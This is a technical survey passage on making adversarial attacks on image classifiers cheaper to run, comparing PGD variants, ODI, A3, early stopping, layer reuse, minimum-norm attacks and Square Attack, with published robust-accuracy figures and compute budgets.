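If random starts all give nearly the same scores, the attack can choose starts that don't. Output-diversified initialisation (ODI), from Tashiro and colleagues, draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each class and collects these numbers in a vector $w$. It then changes the image so as to raise the weighted sum of the scores, $w \cdot z(x)$. In the ℓ∞ case each step is

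$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x (w \cdot z(x^k)))\right).$$

Logits tend to rise for classes with positive weights and fall for those with negative weights. ODI normally takes two such steps of size $\eta = \varepsilon$ from a random point, and PGD starts where they end. Each restart draws a new weight vector $w$.

Each ODI step takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as a PGD iteration, so the two steps use four passes per restart. That equals 10% of the passes in a 20-iteration PGD run and 40% of those in a five-iteration run.

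Tashiro and colleagues found that, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the score vectors of two starting points was 0.38 with uniform random starts and 6.41 with ODI. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, because PGD pushes every start in much the same direction.

They then compared the two kinds of start at equal compute, using 20 restarts and shortening each PGD run by two steps to offset the compute ODI uses. ODI lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet model, but only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. On the six published defences, ODI lowered accuracy by a further 0.8 to 4.5 points for five and by 17 points for the sixth, which dropped from third place under a single PGD run to last.

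ODI can greatly reduce the number of iterations an attack needs. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD attack left 44.51% accuracy after 180,000 iterations per image, and ODI left slightly less after 400. In Liu and colleagues' tests of a more recent CIFAR-10 defence, changing the starting points also helped more than adding iterations. PGD left 60.78% accuracy with 100 iterations per image and 60.65% with 500, whereas ODI left 59.88% with 100.

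All these results use several restarts, and the advantage doesn't always hold for a single run. Tashiro and colleagues note that the first ODI run is sometimes worse than an ordinary run, because a random direction in the scores may lead away from any misclassification. With several restarts, at least one direction usually helps.

ODI also suits short runs poorly because its two steps of size ε can push a pixel from anywhere in its range to either edge. If the pixel ends at the wrong edge, PGD needs eight steps of size ε/4 to move it to the other. A ten-iteration run has exactly eight PGD steps left after ODI, and a five-iteration run has three, too few to return the pixel even to its original value. Otherwise, changing the number or size of the ODI steps is unlikely to matter much, since ten combinations gave average accuracies within 0.05 points of each other over 20 restarts.

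### Learning from earlier starts

ODI draws its directions from the same distribution for every model. Liu and colleagues examined the directions that led to successful attacks on 11 defended models and found a different bias for each model. For some models, attacks succeeded more often when the starting point lowered the correct class's score and raised the score of the class the model ended up predicting. For others, attacks succeeded more often when the starting point raised the correct class's score, which the researchers suspect is a sign of gradient masking.

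Their Adaptive Auto Attack (A3) uses this bias. In its first round, it attacks every image from an ordinary ODI start and records the weight vectors that led to successful attacks. It then sums these vectors and keeps the sign of each class's total. In later rounds, it draws the correct class's weight from between −0.5 and 0.1 if that class's sign is negative, and from between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive. One other class, picked at random, gets a weight of 0.8 or −0.8 according to its sign, and the remaining weights stay random.

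A3 also stops attacking images it seems unlikely to succeed on. At the start of each round, it ranks the images by their margin loss and drops those with the lowest values. It drops none in the first round, 10% in the second, 20% in the third and so on, up to 97%. The remaining images get 25 iterations in the first round and five more in each round after that, up to 50.

A dropped image counts as correctly classified, so dropping the wrong images can only leave the measured accuracy too high. To check the ranking by loss, Liu and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations on five models and marked the images that were eventually misclassified. After 100 iterations, these images were typically in the top 60% by loss, and later they were within the top 5%. Dropping many images after the first few dozen iterations would therefore be risky, but the ranking becomes more reliable as the attack goes on.

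The table compares A3 with AutoAttack and with PGD or ODI run for 100 iterations split across four restarts. All the models are CIFAR-10 classifiers. The pass counts are averages over all 10,000 test images, based on the published totals.

| Defence | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A3 | AutoAttack passes | A3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, adversarially trained | 60.55% | 60.23% | 60.04% | 59.98% | 5,890 | 610 |
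| TRADES, adversarially trained | 54.02% | 53.31% | 53.08% | 53.01% | 5,240 | 541 |
| Feature scattering | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.62% | 36.31% | 3,820 | 1,646 |
| "Regularization" | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% | 0.89% | 540 | 333 |

A3 gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on each of 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, by 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. The saving was much smaller on the two unusual defences at the bottom of the table, where short attacks also did worst.

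A3 used more compute than the PGD and ODI runs in the table, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of learned starts. In a separate test, ODI and the learned starts each ran for 150 iterations, and no images were dropped. The learned starts lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points more than ODI did on seven ordinary models, and by 0.39 to 2.51 points more on four that resist short attacks. Reversing the learned signs made the attack weaker than ODI on all 11 models, by almost 15 points on the "Regularization" defence.

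On most models, then, ODI provides most of the benefit, and the other two ideas add smaller gains. On the more recent defence mentioned above, robust accuracy after 500 iterations was 60.65% with PGD, 59.74% with ODI, 59.65% after learning was added, and 59.51% with all three. A3's first round takes 32 iterations per image, seven for the start and 25 for the attack. Its learning can only begin after that round, so A3 can't help an evaluator who has only 20 iterations.

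Scionis and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole attacks. Their greedy procedure divides a given number of queries among a collection of attacks and drops any attack that receives none.

### Stopping on success

The simplest way to save passes is to stop attacking an image once the model misclassifies it. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) always runs every iteration without checking whether the attack has already succeeded.

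Checking for misclassification at every iteration requires almost no extra computation, because each forward pass already computes the scores. It can also make the attack stronger. The model may misclassify an image at iteration 3 but classify it correctly again at iteration 20, so an evaluator who checks only the final point would miss the error.

Most successful attacks need only a few iterations. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD with a step size of ε/4 on 12 defended models, allowing up to 1,000 iterations per image. Among the images on which PGD succeeded, the median number of iterations needed was two on one model and three on the other 11.

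The total saving depends on how many images break. If the attack breaks a share $s$ of the images it starts on, after $k$ iterations on average, stopping on success saves a share

$$s\left(1 - \frac{k}{T}\right)$$

of a $T$-iteration attack. One of the 12 models, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, classified 8,353 of 10,000 clean images correctly. PGD broke 2,392 of them in an average of 3.18 iterations and failed on the other 5,961. For PGD-20, running every attack to the end would take about 167,000 iterations, and stopping on success would take about 127,000, a saving of 24%. An undefended model that fails on nearly every image after three iterations would save about 85%.

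The iterations saved by stopping when the attack succeeds on an image can be used for a second run on the remaining images, or for longer runs. To save time as well, the code has to replace the successfully attacked images in the batch with others.

An evaluator shouldn't stop at the first success if the defence is randomised, because the same image may fail on another run. Stopping then also changes the result when the goal is a high loss, as in standard adversarial training, because more steps could still raise the loss after the image is misclassified.

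### Stopping at a repeated point

An attack on a robust image can also stop early if further iterations provably cannot help. Fixed-step sign PGD often reaches such a point because each pixel can take only a few values, nine if the run starts from the original image with a step of ε/4 (ignoring pixels near black or white). The run must eventually repeat an image and then cycle, although with 3,072 pixels the limited number of values does not guarantee a repeat within a practical number of iterations.

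In practice, runs repeat much sooner, because clipping holds many pixels still. Suppose the radius is 8, the step is 2, and the image has two pixels. The first pixel is at an offset of 8 and its gradient stays positive, so clipping returns it to 8 after every step. The second pixel's gradient is positive at an offset of 2 and negative at 4. The run then alternates between (8, 2) and (8, 4) indefinitely. On a real image, the same happens once every pixel is either stuck at a clipping limit or moving back and forth.

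Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as it returns to an earlier point. This doesn't lower the attack's success rate. Under fixed-step PGD, the current image alone determines the next one, so $x^{t+1} = F(x^t)$ for some fixed function $F$. If $x^t = x^s$ for an earlier iteration $s$, then $x^{t+1} = x^{s+1}$, $x^{t+2} = x^{s+2}$ and so on, and every later image is one the attack has already tried. None of those fooled the model, or the attack would have stopped, so no later iteration can succeed.

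The argument holds only if predictions and gradients are deterministic, which rules out randomised defences. The attack must also use a fixed step size, a fixed loss and no momentum. With momentum, the next image depends on earlier movements as well as the current image, so a run can reach the same image twice and leave in different directions. A repeated image therefore doesn't prove that a run is looping if the attack is APGD, decays its step size or switches losses.

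To save memory, Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of each altered image instead of the image itself. If two different images shared a fingerprint, the attack would stop too soon. Such matches apparently did not affect their results, since PGD gave the same robust accuracy with and without cycle detection on each of the 12 models, six of which are shown in the table.

| Model | Median iterations, broken images | Median iterations, surviving images | Iterations saved |
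|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 | 33 | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10, network by Carmon and colleagues | 3 | 442 | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 3 | 34 | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive-smoothing model | 2 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 3 | 82 | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3 | 578 | 41.7% |

The baseline already stopped on success, so the savings from cycle detection are additional. On the ResNet-18, cycle detection reduced PGD's iterations by 96%, from 5,968,606 to 215,905, and its running time by 93%.

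On two CIFAR-100 models, however, at least half the surviving images used all 1,000 iterations without repeating. Cycle detection saved under 2% of the iterations on these models, and computing the fingerprints made the evaluation up to 1.9% slower. Neither clean accuracy nor the number of broken images predicts which models will behave this way.

The 96% saving also depends on the limit of 1,000 iterations. With a limit of 100, Doldo and colleagues report savings of 20% to 60% in several cases. A 20-step attack leaves little to save, because even on the ResNet-18, where runs repeat soonest, the median surviving run lasts 33 iterations. Stopping on success would still save 24%.

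### Reusing layer computations

An attack could reduce the compute per iteration instead of the number of iterations. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, start from the observation that consecutive attack images are very similar, so many layers compute nearly the same thing each time. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, each layer's inputs changed by 1.2% to 9.1% at the first comparison between iterations. A few iterations later, no layer's inputs changed by more than about 1% per iteration. In an ordinarily trained model, some layers' inputs still changed by about 10%.

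Their attack, Spiking-PGD, measures how much a layer's input has changed since the previous iteration. If the relative change reaches a threshold $\rho$, it computes the layer in full:

$$\frac{\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|}{\|a_t\|} \geq \rho.$$

If not, it reuses the layer's previous output. That output was not computed from the current image, so ordinary backpropagation would return a zero gradient and the attack would stop changing the image. Spiking-PGD instead uses a surrogate gradient, which it gets by backpropagating the gradient at the reused output through the layer's weights. In an ablation, this made the attack much stronger, especially when the compute budget was small.

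Hou and colleagues measure computation as the share of full layer computations the attack performs, with 20 ordinary iterations as 100%. They compare Spiking-PGD with PGD, MI-FGSM and I-FGSM (iterated FGSM), and reduce these baselines' computation by giving them fewer iterations. On ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than all three at every level of computation, and its lead was largest at the lowest level. MI-FGSM was the best baseline. Spiking-PGD also beat PGD in most comparisons on two graph datasets, where the attack changes links between documents instead of pixels.

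The lead at small budgets may reflect step size as much as reuse. Hou and colleagues changed only the baselines' number of iterations, keeping their other original settings. With Mądry and colleagues' step of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, PGD from the original image could only just reach the edge of the allowed region at the 20% budget (four iterations) and would get halfway at 10%. A larger step would remove this handicap without adding iterations.

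Spiking-PGD may effectively be taking larger steps. If it reuses the first layer's output, every later layer receives the same input as before, so the network returns the same scores and the attack repeats its previous direction. Four steps of 2/255 in the same direction have the same effect as one step of 8/255. The threshold test compares each input only with the previous iteration's, so small changes can add up without triggering a full computation. PGD-5 with a well-chosen step size would therefore be a more informative baseline than PGD-5 with a step size meant for longer runs.

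The published share of computation may also understate the attack's work. Reused layers skip their forward computation, but computing their surrogate gradients still requires multiplying by the layer's weights in the backward pass. If the published share counts only forward computations, a share $p$ corresponds to about $(1+p)/2$ of the attack's arithmetic, since the forward and backward passes take roughly equal work. A nominal 30% would then be 65%, equivalent to 13 PGD iterations out of 20 instead of six. Hou and colleagues report no running times for the attack, which also needs time to check for changes, store old outputs and insert surrogate gradients.

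The gradients also repeat less than the layer inputs do. Hou and colleagues write that both become highly similar after a few iterations, but in their measurements of the ordinary model, gradients at the last layer still changed by 64% to 74% per iteration. In the adversarially trained model, those gradients changed by around 20%.

They also used Spiking-PGD to generate the attacks in adversarial training, starting with a high threshold and lowering it to zero over 200 epochs. A parameter λ sets how fast it falls. The text reports that λ = 2 nearly matched ordinary adversarial training with under 30% of the computation, but the paper's own table has a higher figure:

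| Training attack | Share of full computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100% | 80.18% | 48.75% |
| Spiking-PGD, λ = 1 | 28% | 85.25% | 43.66% |
| Spiking-PGD, λ = 2 | 44% | 82.33% | 47.45% |
| Spiking-PGD, λ = 3 | 56% | 81.09% | 48.88% |
| Spiking-PGD, constant threshold 0.025 | 45% | 80.52% | 48.78% |

The only schedule shown here that stays below 30% of the full layer computations lost five points of robust accuracy. The paper also lists the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which is almost the same for this schedule as for ordinary training, but only because clean accuracy rose as robustness fell. Matching ordinary training's robust accuracy took about 45% of the layer computations, or perhaps 72% of the attack's arithmetic if the 45% leaves out the backward work.

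With a constant threshold of 0.05, the share fell to 14.29% and robust accuracy to 37.59%. A seven-step attack would give that share, one seventh, if it computed the network once and reused the result for the other six steps. Such an attack would be FGSM taken in small steps, because every step would use the same gradient.

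## Alternatives to projected gradient descent

PGD and its variants are fixed-radius attacks, which search for any perturbation within a given radius ε that makes the model err. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error and returns its size for each image.

### One run for every radius

Suppose a minimum-norm attack runs on five images that the model classifies correctly. The smallest successful changes it finds have ℓ∞ sizes of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. An image survives at a given radius if its number is larger than the radius, so one run gives a robust accuracy for every radius:

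| Radius (in 1/255) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving images | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

PGD with a radius of 8 could break the first three images, leaving a measured accuracy of 40%. The same run would prove that accuracy at radius 12 is at most 40%, but it would give no figure for radius 4.

Each figure in the table is still an upper bound, but missing a smaller change affects the measured accuracy at a given radius only if the smaller change is within that radius and the one found is not. If a short run found a change of size 9 instead of 7 for the third image, measured accuracy at radius 8 would rise to 60%, while the figures at 4 and 12 would stay the same.

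An evaluator who cares about a single radius doesn't need to know the smallest adversarial change for each image. At radius 8, a change of size 5 already shows that the attack succeeds on the first image, so the iterations that reduce it to 3 don't affect the result. Croce and Hein point out that FAB can stop on an image once it finds a change within the smallest radius of interest.

PGD can also cover several radii without a full run at each. An image that fails at one radius fails at every larger one, so the evaluator can run a binary search for each image, starting at the middle radius. With five radii, this takes at most three runs per image. Three runs of PGD-20 use 120 passes, enough for 60 iterations of a minimum-norm attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration.

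### DeepFool

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the model as linear around the current point and jumps to where the linear version would change its answer. With two classes, let $s(x)$ be the correct class's score minus the other's. The shortest ℓ2 move to the linearised boundary is

$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|\nabla s(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla s(x).$$

The linear model in the first section had a lead of 0.5 and weights $(2, -1, 0.5, -3)$, whose squares sum to 14.25. The move is therefore $-0.035$ times the weights, or $(-0.070, 0.035, -0.018, 0.105)$. It has length 0.13 and reduces the lead to zero. The ℓ∞ version divides the lead by the sum of the absolute weights and shifts each input by $0.5/6.5 = 0.077$. These two distances agree with the earlier result that a radius of 0.1 was enough for the ℓ∞ attacker but not the ℓ2 attacker.

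On a curved surface, one jump usually isn't enough. For example, if a model has a single input and a lead of $s(x) = x^2 - 1$, successive jumps from $x = 2$ land at 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. The model still classifies all three points correctly because they are above the boundary at 1. DeepFool therefore goes slightly further than the formula requires. If each jump were 5% longer, the third would land at 0.9996, which the model misclassifies.

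With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class and steps towards the nearest. Like untargeted FAB, it needs the gradient of every class score, so an iteration can take one forward and ten backward passes on CIFAR-10. In AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues that caps attacks at 2,000 passes, the Foolbox library's ℓ∞ version averaged 257 passes per image on CIFAR-10, compared with the 200 that PGD-100 uses.

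DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it finds and doesn't try to shrink the change. If it is interrupted before then, it produces no adversarial input. A finished run produces a valid one, but the change is often larger than necessary. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein measured an average ℓ∞ change of 0.032 for DeepFool and 0.024 for FAB. The usual radius of 8/255, or 0.031, lies between these averages.

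### Carlini–Wagner

The ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner turns the search into a single minimisation by adding a penalty for correct classification:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; 0\right).$$

The first term penalizes large perturbations. The second is positive until the model misclassifies the input, and $c$ sets its weight. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass.

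The attack depends on a good value of $c$. In the linear example, any $c$ below 0.07 puts the minimum at a point that the model still classifies correctly. With $c = 0.05$, the attack settles where the lead is 0.14, and more iterations can't produce an error. An outer search therefore runs the attack repeatedly, raising $c$ after failures and lowering it after successes.

This outer search greatly increases the number of iterations the attack needs. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) allowed nine values of $c$ with up to 250 iterations each. Croce and Hein allowed 40 values and 10,000 iterations. A total budget of 100 iterations would leave about 11 for each of nine values.

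If the search is cut short, the attack may end without an adversarial input. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues limited the search and the attack's iterations to 2,000 passes in total. Under this limit, two libraries' ℓ∞ versions of the attack found adversarial inputs for only 86% of CIFAR-10 images, even though the benchmark did not limit the size of the perturbation.

### DDN and FMN

Two later attacks avoid the penalty by adjusting the radius during the run. After each gradient step, they shrink the radius if the model misclassifies the input and enlarge it if it doesn't. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD.

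DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) works only in ℓ2. After each gradient step, it rescales the perturbation so that its norm equals the current radius. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports results comparable to those of the best ℓ2 attacks in far fewer iterations.

The starting radius matters in a short run. If each success reduces the radius by 5%, ten successes in a row leave it at about 60% of its initial value, and going from 1.0 to below 0.5 takes 14 successes.

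FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) sets its own starting radius. Until it finds a misclassified point, it sets the radius to the size of the current perturbation plus the estimated distance to the boundary, using the same linear estimate as DeepFool. After the first success, it adjusts the radius in small proportional steps. For example, with a radius of 8 and a 5% adjustment, the radius falls to 7.6 if the model misclassifies the current point, then to 7.22 if it misclassifies the next one. If the following point is classified correctly, the radius rises to 7.58. The adjustments shrink over the run so that the radius settles.

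FMN also differs from DDN in using the margin loss instead of cross-entropy and in projecting the perturbation only when it exceeds the radius. This lets FMN work with other norms, including ℓ∞.

A DDN or FMN run that is stopped early still provides the adversarial input with the smallest perturbation found so far, if it has found any. FMN can guarantee that it has one by starting from an image of another class. It first uses ten forward passes to find a point near the decision boundary on the line between the two images. These passes take half the compute of a PGD-10 run.

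Pintor and colleagues counted the forward passes each attack needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 passes. The table gives their figures for untargeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 models. DDN, FMN and Carlini–Wagner make a backward pass for each forward pass, so their total passes are about twice the figures shown.

| Attack | Norm | Mądry and colleagues' network | Carmon and colleagues' network | ℓ2-trained network |
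|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 | 67 | 39 | 33 |
| DDN | ℓ2 | 13 | 20 | 4 |
| FMN | ℓ2 | 28 | 23 | 7 |
| FAB | ℓ2 | 18 | 28 | 14 |
| FMN | ℓ∞ | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| FAB | ℓ∞ | 50 | 50 | 54 |

These are the smallest budgets with published results for DDN and FMN, but they probably understate the compute. The study's curves show the best of several runs for each image, and the runs differ in settings or starting point. FMN had 12 runs, so if the table was made the same way, 22 forward passes per run would total 264 per image.

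The runs were also planned for up to 1,000 iterations, so FMN's step size and radius adjustments had barely begun to shrink after 22. A run planned for 22 iterations would take different steps, so, as with APGD, we can't judge a short run's performance from the start of a long one.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD at 1,000 forward passes on two undefended ImageNet models. In ℓ2, FMN's success rate was higher by 4.1 and 4.8 percentage points. In ℓ∞, it was 4.2 points higher on one model and equal to PGD's on the other, but PGD may have been at a disadvantage because the smallest step size they tried for it was 0.001, while the radius was 0.0004. If 0.001 was the size of a sign step, PGD could only move between corners of the allowed box.

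### Tuning FMN

Untuned FMN is a weaker attack than APGD on robust models. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) tested it on nine CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models, all trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. At the usual radius, model accuracy was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher under FMN than under the better of two APGD runs, one with cross-entropy loss and one with DLR loss.

They then made FMN's loss, optimiser and step schedule interchangeable, which gave 12 configurations. For each model and configuration, they ran 32 trials of 200 iterations. After the first eight trials, they used a statistical model of the earlier results to choose settings for each new trial that would minimise the median change. They attacked the test images with the three best configurations.

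The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 test images for five of the 12 models.

| Model | Untuned FMN | Better APGD run | Top-ranked tuned FMN | Best of three tuned FMNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (diffusion data) | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 61.9% | 60.8% | 59.7% | not reported |
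| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 61.9% | 60.5% | 60.0% | not reported |

The best of the three tuned FMN attacks beat the better of the two APGD attacks on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. This comparison slightly favours FMN because it had more attacks to pick from. The top-ranked FMN configuration alone, which an evaluator would choose in advance, won on four models, tied on one and lost on four. It also won on all three ImageNet models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

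Tuning one configuration on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images takes about 1.6 million passes, and tuning all 12 takes nearly 20 million. Spread over 1,000 test images, that is almost 20,000 passes per image, about twice AutoAttack's total on a surviving image. An evaluator could avoid most of these passes by tuning only the configuration with plain gradient steps, cosine decay and the DLR loss, which ranked in the top three on all nine CIFAR-10 models. With 10,000 test images, tuning it would add 164 passes per image.

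Tuned FMN is more attractive when an evaluator needs the whole range of radii. On one batch of CIFAR-10 images, a single FMN run took about five seconds and found a median change of 0.053. APGD took 15 to 16 seconds to reach 0.054 by searching over radii. The 0.001 difference means little because the search tested radii no closer together than 1/255, or about 0.004. FMN's five seconds exclude tuning, which took 263 seconds per configuration.

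### FAB

FAB starts with the same linear estimate as DeepFool but tries to stay close to the original image. At each iteration, it finds the shortest move to the linearised boundary from the current point $x^k$ and from the original image $x$. If these moves are $d^k$ and $d$, the next point is

$$x^{k+1} = (1-a)\,(x^k + \eta\, d^k) + a\,(x + \eta\, d),$$

clipped to valid pixel values. Croce and Hein set $\eta$ to 1.05 on CIFAR-10, so both moves go 5% past the estimated boundary. The weight $a$ is $\|d^k\|/(\|d^k\| + \|d\|)$ with a maximum of 0.1. If the current point is 1 unit from the boundary and the original image is 8 units away, the ratio is 0.11 and FAB uses 0.1.

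Whenever the new point fools the model, FAB records it if it is the closest success so far, then moves a tenth of the way back to the original image, which gradually reduces the change. If FAB is stopped early, it has the closest success so far, or nothing if it has not yet fooled the model. The targeted version needs three passes per iteration, although Cinà and colleagues found code that makes an extra backward pass by computing the two classes' gradients separately.

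Croce and Hein compared one 100-iteration run of FAB with one 150-iteration run of PGD, counting each as 300 passes. PGD used cross-entropy loss and a step size of ε/10. The models below were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Dataset | Radius | DeepFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 53.2% | 49.8% | 49.2% |
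| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32.9% | 30.5% | 23.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.9% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| MNIST | 0.35 | 89.8% | 32.1% | 48.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 4/255 | 53.0% | 45.4% | 47.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 8/255 | 19.4% | 6.2% | 6.8% |

Even with 100 starts, PGD left the CIFAR-10 model with 29.6% accuracy at 8/255, nearly six points more than one run of FAB did. But at the larger MNIST radius, FAB left accuracy almost 17 points higher than PGD did.

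The compute was not equal, because the comparison used the untargeted version of FAB and counted its class gradients as one backward pass, which understates the work. Croce and Hein's timings for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images imply about 121 seconds for one FAB run and 64 for one PGD run at a single radius. FAB still saves time if the evaluator wants results at all five radii Croce and Hein tested.

FAB has no step size, and multiplying the model's scores by a constant doesn't affect it. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues, where accuracy was 90.2% under cross-entropy PGD and 0.3% under FAB. But margin-loss PGD did almost as well as FAB on what appears to be the same defence in the comparison of losses above, so the result is mainly an argument against cross-entropy.

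### Random search and transferred images

Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al.) is the gradient-free member of AutoAttack. It works at a fixed radius. Its ℓ∞ version changes one random square of the image at a time, setting the pixels in it to ε above or below their original values in each colour channel. It keeps the new image only if the margin loss rises, and the squares get smaller over the run. If the run is interrupted, the current image is always within the radius, but the model may still classify it correctly.

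When gradients are useful, a few queries of random search make much less progress than a few gradient steps. In the earlier calculation with 3,072 inputs, one sign step shifted the score by 0.96. If the weights had equal absolute sizes, the best of 20 random choices of +ε or −ε for every input would typically shift it by only about 0.03. Square is more efficient because it builds on its successes, but 20 Square queries are still a poor substitute for PGD-10.

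A few hundred queries can reveal more than extra PGD steps if the gradients show one of the warning signs from earlier sections, such as mostly zero entries. On the model with obfuscated gradients from the second section, Square found many errors that APGD and FAB had missed. However, it had up to 5,000 queries per image, and the smallest limit in any evaluation described here is 1,000, for randomised defences.

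A spot check fits even a small budget. Running Square for 500 queries on each of 100 random survivors takes at most 50,000 passes, or an average of five per image on a 10,000-image test set. If Square breaks several of them, the gradient attack has missed real errors. If it breaks none, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that 500 queries would break fewer than about 3% of the survivors. More queries or a better gradient attack might still break some.

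Transferred images require even less computation. The evaluator attacks another model, called the surrogate, and tests whether the resulting images also fool the target. This takes one forward pass per image on the target, plus the attack on the surrogate. The same images can be reused on many targets. If PGD-100 on the surrogate supplies images for ten models, the attack adds 20 passes per image to each evaluation.

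Transfer can work well between related models, as it did for the randomised defences in the second section. *Decoupling Direction and Norm* also reports first place for untargeted attacks in a 2018 competition where entrants could not see the target's gradients. It suggests that adversarially trained surrogates can be effective.

A transferred image that stays within the radius and fools the target is as valid as one PGD finds directly. PGD on the target uses much more information about it, so PGD is probably failing if transferred images succeed on many of the inputs where it did not. If they succeed on none, the surrogate may be too different from the target. Because transfer depends on this similarity, transferred images alone are a poor basis for ranking models.

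### At 10, 20 and 100 iterations

The table shows how many iterations of each alternative would use the same compute as each PGD run. FAB's figures account for its three final passes, and DeepFool's assume ten class gradients per iteration.

| Attack | PGD-10 (20 passes) | PGD-20 (40 passes) | PGD-100 (200 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN or FMN | 10 iterations | 20 | 100 |
| Targeted FAB | 5 iterations | 12 | 65 |
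| DeepFool on CIFAR-10 | 1 iteration | 3 | 18 |
| Carlini–Wagner, nine values of $c$ | 1 iteration each | 2 each | 11 each |
| Square Attack | 20 queries | 40 | 200 |

**Ten iterations.** None of these studies shows an alternative beating a well-tuned PGD at a single radius. In Croce and Hein's curves, FAB often seems to make faster progress than PGD in the first few iterations, but their PGD used a step of ε/10, which is too small for a ten-step run. Transferred images are worth adding if they already exist, because testing them takes only one more pass. FMN can cover several radii without splitting the ten iterations among separate PGD runs, though no published comparison tests it with so few iterations.

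At 20 iterations, DDN and FMN are plausible alternatives to PGD, since both came close to their long-run results within 30 forward passes on the CIFAR-10 models. However, they have not been compared with PGD-20 using one run per image for each attack and an FMN schedule set for 20 iterations. FAB has not been compared with margin-loss PGD in this way either. Twenty iterations are too few for Carlini–Wagner's outer search.

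For a budget of 100 iterations, the closest evidence on FAB is the 300-pass comparison, in which it clearly beat cross-entropy PGD on one CIFAR-10 model and narrowly lost to it on Restricted ImageNet. FMN is competitive with APGD at 200 iterations if the evaluator can spread the tuning over many images. Running Square for 200 queries is more useful than another PGD run only when there are signs that the gradients have failed.

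Newer attacks have mostly been tested with larger budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent performers in AttackBench. σ-zero minimises the number of changed input values, so it isn't an alternative to ℓ∞ PGD. PDPGD does work in ℓ∞, but AttackBench allows up to 2,000 passes, ten times what PGD-100 uses.

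## Why accuracy can stop falling before the worst case is found

### Robust accuracy as a survival curve

Every attacked image has a number of steps to failure, which is the first iteration at which the model misclassifies it. Call this number $\tau_i$ for image $i$. It is 0 if the model already gets the original image wrong and infinite if the attack never succeeds. Robust accuracy after $t$ iterations is the share of the $n$ images that have not yet failed:

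$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \tau_i > t\}.$$

Plotted against $t$, this is a survival curve like those that medical studies draw for patients. Suppose that seven of ten images fail after 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 14 iterations and the other three survive:

| Iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

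An evaluator who stopped at ten iterations would have seen no change since the fifth and would have reported 40% accuracy. Four more iterations would have lowered it to 30%.

With a fixed step size, one PGD-20 run gives the whole accuracy curve up to iteration 20, as long as the code records each image's first failure. This curve can never rise, because a failed image stays failed. Accuracy measured only at the current point of each run can rise, because PGD can move away from a misclassified point, and this has distorted published results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2022) re-evaluated several defences on 100 images each. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, has a very jagged loss surface, and its original evaluation used a version of PGD that returns only its last point. That evaluation left 67% accuracy, but on 23% of the images PGD had found a misclassified point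 earlier in the run and then moved away from it. Recording first failures could have lowered the accuracy by up to 23 points with no extra steps.

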